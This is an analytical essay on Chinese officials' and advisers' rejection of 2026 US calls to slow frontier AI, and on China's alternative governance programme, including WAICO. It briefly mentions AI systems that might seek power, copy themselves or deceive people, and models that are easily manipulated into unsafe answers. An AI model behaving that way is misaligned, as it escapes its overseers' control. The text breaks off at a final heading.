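The panel was part of an international forum on AI cooperation and governance that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had published essays saying that their companies had slowed their work. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January,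 partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost".

*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Faisal and Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account of the discussion. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." He opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design or change their own goals.

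Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gong's model was civil aviation, where airlines and manufacturers follow strict safety rules and still innovate. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the panel, was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. The panellists agreed that the industry already has to deal with it.

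The speakers are advisers, though Kanchwala's headline calls them "Chinese leaders", and their remarks don't commit the government. Gao does have access to the leadership, and lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. The state news agency Xinhua quoted the university hosts and Hong Kong's justice secretary in its report on the forum but left Gao out, so it apparently wasn't trying to spread his remark.

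### Five premises and who holds them

| | Premise | The government | Advisers and state media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety is a pretext for containing China | Makes similar charges about chip rules and distillation; Stan reports that the commerce ministry also made one about Amodei's essay, though its words were probably about distillation | Global Times, China Daily and experts they quote |
| 2 | Development comes first, and late developers have a right to it | Holds this as general policy | Gao Wen, among others |
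| 3 | Excluding China makes loss of control more likely | Holds a milder version, that no country can solve the problem alone | Global Times; China Daily in part |
| 4 | Risk calls for rules on unsafe systems, not on progress | Comes close, by calling for precise regulation and stronger safeguards | Gao Wen and Gong Ke |
| 5 | A country that is behind cannot trust a pace set by the leader | Has not argued this in public | Experts quoted in Global Times |

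The premises apply to different proposals. Suspicion of American motives is a reason to reject an American plan, but it would be a much weaker reason if China helped write the plan and the United States lifted its chip controls. The claims that development comes first and that rules should not interfere with progress would be reasons to reject any slowdown, however fair.

### 1. Safety is a pretext for containing China

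In mid-September Americans were arguing about whether to slow AI down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China, while Amodei wanted a slower pace and tighter chip controls. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times report, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides wanted to contain China. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a China Daily editorial accused Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Faisal attributes much the same charge to the foreign ministry, but neither of the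 ministry's September answers mentions American supremacy.

If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, almost nothing an American could say about the pace of AI would be evidence against the containment theory. Trump has a similar theory. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, he told the head of Nvidia that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who didn't want it to succeed, and added that "that could also be China".

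The best evidence for the charge is Amodei's own essay, which paired the slowdown with chip controls and called for keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The timing also helps the Chinese case, because Anthropic supported controls before it planned to slow down. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeff Ding, discusses a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic already wanted to keep controlled chips from Chinese laboratories because of the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. But "pretext" is the wrong word, because Anthropic had already argued openly for chip controls and didn't need a safety scare to disguise them.

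Many people who want to slow AI down have no such aim. The Future of Life Institute's two appeals did not ask for export controls. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" the industry (Euronews, *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit*, 2026).

Chinese scientists are the hardest group for the theory to explain. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, said in 2024 that AI was a greater threat to human existence than nuclear or biological weapons, according to Mint's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?*. According to MIRI, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term.

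Such warnings don't necessarily imply a desire to slow down, but some Chinese scientists have also supported limits on AI development. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In March 2024, an international panel meeting in Beijing had asked researchers to shut down any model that appeared to seek power or showed signs of copying itself or deceiving people.

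Yao and Zhang are very unlikely to want to contain China. The cautious scientists include insiders such as Yao and Xue Lan, who are prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that represents China abroad and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds it credible when the association's leaders say they have official support, though the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear. Chinese academics also don't always treat American proposals as plots. An analysis from Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for a conditional pause as a way to gain time for safety work.

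#### Do controls buy time for safety?

Supporters of chip controls reply that holding China back improves safety. A company with a year's lead, unlike one with a few weeks' lead, can spend months testing a model without losing its place. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei calling this "breathing room". The controls seem to hold China back. Qian considers advanced chips and memory the main limit on China's computing power.

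The argument that a lead buys time for safety works only if Americans use the time that way. Anthropic and OpenAI have used some of it for safety, while Trump has called the danger a "hoax". Nobody has decided how large a lead would be enough, either. When Qian asked people in Washington, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better, so the US may never decide it is far enough ahead to slow down.

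Qian thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because Americans keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but power can't replace missing chips. Americans also worry that Chinese researchers are going home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

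Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and thinks tighter controls will undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. Ding thinks the benefit might still outweigh that harm, but that Anthropic should admit the harm exists.

### 2. Development comes first, and late developers have a right to it

The Chinese government has held some version of this premise for decades. In 2024 the science minister, Yin Hejun, used an old Party slogan to argue that development, including AI development, was China's greatest source of security. At a Beijing forum in March 2026, Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, listed speed first among four goals for AI, ahead of fairness, low energy use and safety, according to a summary by the China Development Research Foundation. Guo Jiakun made a diplomatic version of the same argument in January 2025, when he complained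 that American chip rules denied developing countries the right to progress. But the foreign ministry didn't use this argument when reporters asked about a slowdown.

Amodei's essay contains some of the best evidence that delay is harmful. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, slowing AI down will also cause deaths, and a poor country with few doctors may have the most to lose.

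But "development" can mean building more capable models or using existing ones, and much of the growth that China's planners want comes from using them. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes applying AI one of its main strategies, and officials urge manufacturers to digitalise, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A limit on training new frontier models wouldn't stop a factory in Chongqing from using existing models. Ding, who has studied more than ten earlier technologies of comparable reach, found that they took a long time to spread through economies and armies. If AI follows that pattern, Chinese companies have years of work left to do with today's models.

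China's claim to be a late developer is also weaker in AI than elsewhere. Its income per person is still far below America's, but CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an essay from a Tsinghua University research centre, describes a growing perception that China is no longer just catching up and has become one of the world's leading AI powers. Even if China's claim to catch up were sound, it would support a slowdown that starts once the country behind has drawn level. China has long defended a similar rule in climate talks, where it wants rich countries to cut their emissions first.

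Eric Xu of Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, has a more unusual reason for speed. According to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), he said in September that Chinese laboratories could not yet see the risks that American ones report, and should build faster. Xu is in effect saying that China hasn't reached the point at which a pause becomes useful, which is similar to Amodei's reason for thinking a pause premature in 2023.

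That may be true, but it can't stay true for long if Chinese models are only months behind. A laboratory that speeds up will also have less time to prepare for risks it can't yet foresee. Xu has a commercial interest too, since faster training in China means more demand for Huawei's chips.

### 3. Excluding China makes loss of control more likely

Global Times warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. It added, "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." Guo made the argument officially, saying that individual countries or companies can hardly find an effective solution by themselves.

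The facts support this premise well. An AI system that escaped human control would not stay inside the country that built it, and Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier to build one. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. If Chinese engineers never learn what went wrong in an American accident, they may repeat it. According to The News International, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told The Guardian that neither government appears ready for a real loss of control.

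Chip controls might also make a future agreement harder to enforce. Ding mentions the possibility of using AI chips themselves to verify how their owners use them. Inspectors would find this easier if both countries bought the same chips, but controls give China a reason to develop its own.

But a government can keep chips from a company and still share safety findings with it. A company with fewer chips may also take longer to build a dangerous system. In theory, fewer competitors could mean more danger or less. Ding cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. When each team knows only its own ability, an extra team makes disaster more likely if ability matters little compared with neglecting safety, but can make it less likely if ability matters a lot. Nobody knows which case describes the United States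 and China.

If the premise is true, it is a reason for China to join a slowdown and help write its terms. Amodei's proposal for worldwide pacing would partly allow this, though he would have the democracies agree among themselves first.

### 4. Risk calls for rules on unsafe systems, not on progress

Gao objects that a slowdown is too blunt. A general limit would delay a model that designs medicines along with one that attacks computers, whereas a rule about dangerous abilities would affect only the second. Chinese officials reason similarly when they call for governance to catch up with technology. For example, Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "losing control" if regulation lags, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

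China's practice is broadly consistent with this. Wang describes a step-by-step approach in which the government has kept a register of algorithms since 2022 and this year shifted its focus from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Such rules can restrict a product without dictating how fast the whole industry develops.

A rule on unsafe systems works only if someone can recognise one in time, and Xue warned in Hong Kong that the companies themselves may not be able to. If they can't, regulators would have to wait for an accident or make developers prove that a system is safe before going further, which takes time. In aviation, Gong's example, a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until regulators have certified it, which usually takes years. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators around the world grounded it, starting with China's, and American airlines could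 not fly it again for about twenty months. An equally strict system for AI would slow frontier development considerably, even if nobody called it a slowdown.

Gao's exception also covers much of what worries Amodei, since an AI system that builds its own successor could well exceed its original design. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that in November Amodei asked for a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model could help train the next one. Such a law would regulate one kind of system, as Gao prefers, and would also limit the pace of development. Xataka concludes that the two sides disagree about whether to slow the whole industry or only dangerous systems.

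Even the safety framework that China released on 14 September calls for vigilance about whether the "speed and direction" of AI may exceed human control. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

Gao and the American companies still disagree about the burden of proof. Gao would let development continue unless a system has particular dangerous features. For the most capable systems, OpenAI has proposed allowing further advances only after developers have demonstrated their safeguards. Gao's rule is less burdensome and just as safe if dangerous features are easy to detect, but it will let some dangerous systems through if those features appear late or a model can hide them.

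### 5. A country that is behind cannot trust a pace set by the leader

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expects Beijing to think similarly. Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China won't put at risk after years of narrowing the gap, and says Beijing is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Some analysts regard chip controls as a slowdown that Washington has already imposed on China alone. Chinese officials haven't made this argument themselves, perhaps because they would have to admit China is behind.

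Americans have doubts about the leader's motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. This distrust is a reason to have somebody else set the pace, such as a public regulator or a joint body of both countries. Gong's alternative is less convincing. Evidence is a reasonable guide, but Karpf and Amodei both blame market forces for the danger.

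Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, but Anthropic and OpenAI both say they did. Besides postponing its next model, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work. In September, OpenAI temporarily suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it asked roughly a quarter of its production engineers to concentrate on safety. These delays are short and hard for a foreign government to check, but they are more than Ma expected.

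#### Would China keep an agreement?

Many Americans distrust China in the same way, expecting it to sign limits and then break them. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. American sceptics can point to 2015, when Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets through hacking. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise, which China denies. Chinese sceptics can cite, for example, Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement, which China had helped to negotiate.

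Such histories are a good reason not to rely on promises, but they don't show that an agreement with inspections would fail, since inspections exist for parties that don't trust each other. However, nobody yet knows how to inspect AI training well enough to verify compliance. People who predict that China would cheat also assume that it would gain a lot from a secret lead, but Chinese leaders who feared losing control of AI might have their own reasons to keep to the limits.

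### An illustration of what each side fears

The following numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose a single index measures how capable AI models are. The leader and the follower both gain 14 points a year, and the follower is 3.5 points behind. The follower therefore lags by three months, meaning its present score is the one the leader had three months ago. The table shows what happens if one or both change their pace for a year.

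| Case | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 14 | 14 | Follower 3.5 points and 3 months behind |
| Both halve their pace | 7 | 7 | Follower 3.5 points and 6 months behind |
| Both slow, and chip controls cut the follower further | 7 | 5 | Follower 5.5 points and over 9 months behind |
| Only the leader slows | 7 | 14 | Follower level after 6 months, then 3.5 points ahead |
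| Only the follower slows | 14 | 7 | Follower 10.5 points and 9 months behind |

An equal slowdown leaves the gap in points unchanged but doubles the lag in months, because the leader now needs six months to gain 3.5 points. A Chinese negotiator could truthfully say that China was twice as far behind, even though an American negotiator could point to an unchanged gap in points. The gap in points matters more for comparing what the models can do, while the lag in months matters more for judging how long the leader has to turn an advantage into weapons or products.

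China has the most reason to fear a slowdown combined with chip controls, which is roughly what Amodei proposed. The follower would comply with the slowdown and still end up with three times its original lag. Measured by that lag, the controls would hurt it about as much as if the leader had cheated by continuing at full speed.

The American fear is that only the leader would slow down. The leader could then delay its progress only by the length of its lead before the follower caught up. Graylin puts the American lead at two or three months. If the lead is three months and the leader works at half speed, the follower would catch up in six months, and the leader would have gained three months for safety work. Amodei's second essay puts the lead at six to twelve months, according to Xataka. If that is right, the follower would need one to two years to catch up at that pace, and the leader would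 have gained six to twelve months for safety work. A lone slowdown would then be much less risky.

The example assumes that progress is steady, that a single score can measure it, that both countries can halve their pace at once and that neither country's pace depends on the other's. If Chinese companies rely on distillation, as the American agencies allege, they would slow down as they approached the leader because they would have less to copy. Chip controls also take time to work, since companies keep the chips they already have. The cut from 7 points to 5 is invented, but Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said in January that the controls constrained them. One analyst suspected that the executives were lobbying Beijing to let their companies buy Nvidia chips.

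### Does the race have a single winner?

Whether a lag of six or nine months is a disaster depends on what the leader can do with the time. Anthropic argued in its May paper that a government could put a new military capability into use "in weeks, not years". If that is right, even a short lead could be decisive.

Other Americans disagree. Ding found that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and doubts that AI will be much faster. One reader of Ding's newsletter replied that the argument includes little about recursive self-improvement. This is a serious gap, because a small lead could grow quickly if AI built better AI, and the illustration shows only steady progress. Bauschard asks how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination, when that also depends on factories, energy and alliances. If AI became powerful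 enough to make those irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

The more common public view in China is that nobody will win the AI race permanently. The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025) quotes an expert named Lee, who considers the Chinese view of the race more accurate because AI has progressed without any giant step. Lee expects that if one company made a breakthrough, others would catch up within months. Some influential people in China see higher stakes. Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who directs a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence, has compared AI's importance to that of the Mao-era project that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

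The Chinese arguments are hard to reconcile. Officials say that AI is not a zero-sum contest. If they are right, an imperfect joint slowdown would do China little harm, even if it left China somewhat further behind. The fear of falling further behind is a strong reason to refuse a slowdown only if a lead brings lasting power. But if it does, American fears of a Chinese lead are also reasonable, and Chinese officials can't dismiss them as zero-sum thinking.

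## What China proposes in place of limits

Chinese officials have put forward their own programme alongside their accusations. Since 2023 they have published two policy documents, led the founding of an international organisation and made a proposal to the BRICS countries. Most of the programme is about giving more countries AI models, training and a say in the rules, and very little of it concerns the speed of development.

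### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in Beijing on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington extended its chip controls. The Initiative is a list of principles, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs introduces with the words "we would like to suggest". The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan under the title "Winning the Race".

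Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. Its founding agreement followed in July 2026, and Magliveras (2026), who teaches international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement article by article. The table compares the three texts on the main subjects of the Chinese accusations and on loss of control.

| Subject | 2023 initiative | 2025 action plan | 2026 WAICO agreement |
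|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs | Opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" | No accusation; asks for "global solidarity" | Any country may apply to join |
| Monopoly | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | Wants to "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Aims at a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI |
| Access | AI "available to the public under open-source terms" | "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" | Wider access to AI technologies and services |
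| Loss of control | AI should stay "under human control" | "timely risk assessment" and emergency response | Members address risks together |
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Nobody | Its members, once three countries have ratified it |

In the 2023 initiative, the ministry makes the same complaints as in the chip dispute, without naming the United States. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* points out that much of the remaining language mirrors British and American proposals on testing models and managing risk. ChinaTalk also sees the initiative as a defence of China's access to AI and its sovereignty. The text supports that reading, since the ministry wants companies that sell AI abroad to obey local law strictly and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems".

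The ministry left the accusations out of the 2025 plan and listed 13 areas for joint work, from clean power to technical standards. It also advised countries to avoid "redundant investment", which Chinese planners also worry about in their own provinces. It called for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology but gave no rule for deciding what is sensitive. If each government decides for itself, American officials can defend their chip controls by saying that advanced chips are sensitive.

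### WAICO's members, powers and status

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all 29. Supercar Blondie is a motoring brand and an unusual source for treaty members, but its list includes ten African countries, the same number that The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports, citing Reuters. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more countries that signed two weeks later.

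| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| South-East Asia | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Rest of Asia | China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Iran |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
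| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Fortune (2026) reported that Xi opened the conference the day after the signing and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". The remark was presumably aimed at Washington, but WAICO also depends heavily on one country, China, which proposed it, hosts it and was the first to ratify it.

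WAICO will have a decision-making Council of its members and a Secretariat. The organization is meant to match countries that want AI with suppliers, train people, coordinate technical standards and development strategies, and encourage open-source work. The agreement limits it to civilian AI. Magliveras does not describe any power to inspect laboratories, license models or stop training runs. He thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding principles, but they would not bind the United States unless it joined.

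The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, two-thirds of the members must attend and two-thirds of those voting must agree. Magliveras calculates that 13 of 29 members could pass a decision, and that one member could if WAICO started with three. Both figures are one too low if everyone present votes, because two-thirds of a quorum of 20 rounds up to 14, and two-thirds of a quorum of two rounds up to two. His worry is still reasonable, since the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and a few early members could settle the rules of procedure and the finances before the others join.

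Members will pay according to their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may also adjust for a country's wealth. Companies and individuals can contribute if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund an organisation that coordinates standards for its products.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that WAICO had 38 founding members, that China had ratified first and that it would work to get the organisation running. Four months after Xi announced WAICO's creation, then, the agreement still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, nevertheless praised China for acting fast and wrote that cooperation on governance "can't wait and can't be slow"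 (等不得、慢不得).

The organisation also differs from what the ministry had in mind in 2023, when it supported talks "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution for AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO stands outside the UN system. The UN's leadership doesn't seem to object. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

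At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, Xi proposed an "open source and inclusive AI initiative". This commits governments to even less. BRICS has no founding treaty, so one member's proposal binds nobody, and if the others adopted it they would be making a political promise. The initiative's title refers to access to AI, not loss of control over it. Six BRICS members besides China had signed up to WAICO by the end of July, but India, the summit's host, was not among the first 37 signatories. BRICS gave Xi another way to promote open-source AI to India.

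### What the programme would do to the pace of AI

Nothing in these texts would limit how fast AI develops or how capable a model may become. The closest is the 2023 initiative's line about human control, which is addressed to "R&D entities". A company that took it literally would have to stop if it could not show that it controlled its model. But the ministry proposed no test for control, no capability threshold and nobody to check. Its recommendation of "a gradual approach" refers to how international rules should be made, not to slowing AI development. The initiative came out seven months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, and the ministry did not take up the idea.

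In the 2025 plan, by contrast, the ministry wants governments to "speed up" the building of data centres and computing power, and it encourages "bold experimentation". A Chinese government action plan of 17 July 2026 has a similar emphasis. Its measures include more high-quality data, better access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Most of this is meant to spread AI, though more data and computing power would also help laboratories build stronger models.

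The Chair's Statement from the 2026 conference calls on countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Guo gave much the same answer in September when Bloomberg asked him about slowing down.

### Summit declarations and the United Nations

China has taken part in all four summits in the international series on AI that began in Britain in 2023, and has signed three of the joint texts.

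| Summit | Main point of the joint text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments will work on thresholds for severe risk | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be trustworthy and widely shared | Signed | Signed |

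All four texts are voluntary, but the Seoul ministers came closest to a limit on capability by agreeing to work out when the risks of a frontier model would be severe without further safeguards. China's reasons for not joining the agreement are unclear. A general suspicion of Western-led rule-making would explain the decision as well as an objection to thresholds would. The Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government by joining a voluntary pledge, released at the same summit, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance.

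Chinese officials have more reason to recall the Paris summit than any other, because China signed its statement and the United States refused. But the statement was mainly about access and sustainability, so signing it did not require any country's laboratories to restrain their work. The two governments can still agree on wording that general. Both belong to the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, which issued its *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) at a meeting China hosted in Chengdu. The statement committed members to "deepening exchanges" and "building consensus".

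Chinese diplomats at the United Nations have sometimes been more explicit about AI's dangers. In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that humans must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. This demand is stronger than any in the three texts compared above, but a stop button shuts down a single system that has gone wrong without limiting how fast the whole field advances.

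China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, but the UN currently has no power to limit AI. China's main success there is its resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024 with more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. A few months earlier, China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Both resolutions are only recommendations. The Assembly has since created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and the Chinese government supports both. Magliveras thinks neither can lead to binding law and says that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

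### The August 2026 dispute over membership

Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) records that a journalist asked Lin Jian about a letter that the United States reportedly planned to send to the signatories of its Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The letter would tell them that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". Lin replied on 19 August 2026 that China firmly opposed taking sides and camp-based confrontation, and that all countries had the right to choose their partners "in light of their national conditions and development needs". He also asked for respect for countries' "digital sovereignty".

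Xinhua's account of the question doesn't name WAICO, but it is the obvious candidate, having just gained 37 signatories. If the report was right, "camp-based confrontation" describes this case more fairly than most of the disputes about chips, because a ban on double membership deliberately divides countries into groups. WAICO itself is open to all states without conditions, according to Magliveras. The American side could answer that a partner with access to advanced American technology should not coordinate its AI strategy through an organisation in Shanghai. That concern is real, but it would justify protecting particular technology better than it would justify a general ban on membership. A planned letter also doesn't show that any country actually had to choose.

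Lin's principle also covers countries that choose against China, but Chinese officials have been less willing to accept those choices. When Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, China's foreign ministry urged it to reverse the decision and warned of harm to Swedish companies in China.

### How open the offer is

The best evidence for China's claim of openness is its companies' open-weight models. García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who contributed to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), observes that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others have released increasingly capable models of this kind, which no government can take back once users have downloaded them. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so the Chinese offer is more open on this point. Zheng (2026) describes in *China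 narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* how Beijing has made "open source" and "inclusive AI" part of its argument about global governance.

However, companies made these releases and may stop making them. García Herrero argues that open weights leave a developer with little power to charge for its model, because anyone else can offer the same one. Chinese AI companies also undercut each other's prices so much that technical success brings little profit. If investors lose patience, other companies might follow Alibaba and keep some of their strongest models closed. Openness also creates safety risks. Under the 2023 initiative, people should be able to review, monitor and trace AI, but a developer can't monitor a model that strangers run on their own machines, and users can remove its safeguards. Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier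 to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones.

The Chinese government is also much less open with the technology that it controls directly:

- In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok, it put content-recommendation technology on its list of restricted exports. A buyer could not get the app's algorithm without Beijing's approval.
- Its rare-earth rules of October 2025 required case-by-case review of materials destined for advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. It suspended them a month later under the truce with Trump.
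- According to American press reports in early 2025, officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.
- After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, Chinese regulators reviewed the sale and in April 2026 prohibited it.
- Reports in 2026 said that Beijing had consulted companies about keeping advanced technology from foreign buyers.

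The new export controls on robots fit the same pattern. The reports about travel and consultations are weaker evidence than the published rules, since officials can discuss a restriction and then drop it. A restriction on sales to foreigners need not cover open-weight models. If it did, it would contradict the central part of the programme, because open releases are meant to reach foreign users.

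China's own controls don't make its complaint about American chip rules false. The United States restricts chips that China can't yet match, while most of what China withholds in AI has substitutes elsewhere, with rare earths the large exception. But China's controls also limit access, partly in the name of national security, and some apply beyond its borders. Chinese officials can consistently argue that the American controls go too far, but not that withholding sensitive technology is wrong in principle. The word "non-sensitive" in their 2025 plan suggests that they know this.

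### How developing countries see it

Leaders who came to Shanghai praised the plan. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI. KBC, the Kenyan broadcaster that reported this, used much of the Chinese government's own vocabulary, calling WAICO a step towards making AI "an international public good". Compliments to a host are weak evidence, and the reasons other organisations give are more informative. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, welcomed rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity as well as technologically advanced ones.

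Some governments are more reserved. Thailand's prime minister attended the conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), but Thailand wasn't among the first 37 countries to sign. According to a commentary in India's World, no Western or strongly Western-aligned country joined at the founding, and none is likely to. The magazine interprets the membership as reflecting the geopolitical divisions in AI governance. Chinese officials say they oppose roughly this kind of division into camps, and the agreement doesn't exclude any country.

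The benefits to members are still rather vague. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If all of them went to WAICO's 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. That would help a ministry but would do little to develop a country's AI industry. Xi also announced regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. Blablová suspects that WAICO mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries. But she understands why it appeals to them, since it might bring them AI capabilities, and American policy on foreign access to AI has been confusing and has changed quickly.

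The American chip rule of November 2026 may strengthen that appeal. It extended licence requirements for advanced chips to five countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which are founding members of WAICO. These three had joined four months earlier, so the rule can't explain their decision, but it gives them a grievance that Chinese diplomats can use. China is short of advanced chips itself, so it is not well placed to offer them a substitute.

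Signing the agreement also committed these governments to very little. They owe contributions only once they have ratified it and it has taken effect, and they can withdraw with a year's notice. Ratifications will be a much better measure of how much the members value the offer than the speeches in Shanghai.

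## Limits China supports, at home and on weapons

The Chinese government accuses Washington of invoking security too broadly, but it also imposes many limits on AI in the name of security and supports others abroad. Companies must register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the Chinese public, and Chinese diplomats have asked for international limits on autonomous weapons since at least 2018. Almost none of these limits affect how fast companies build more capable systems.

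### What a model needs before release

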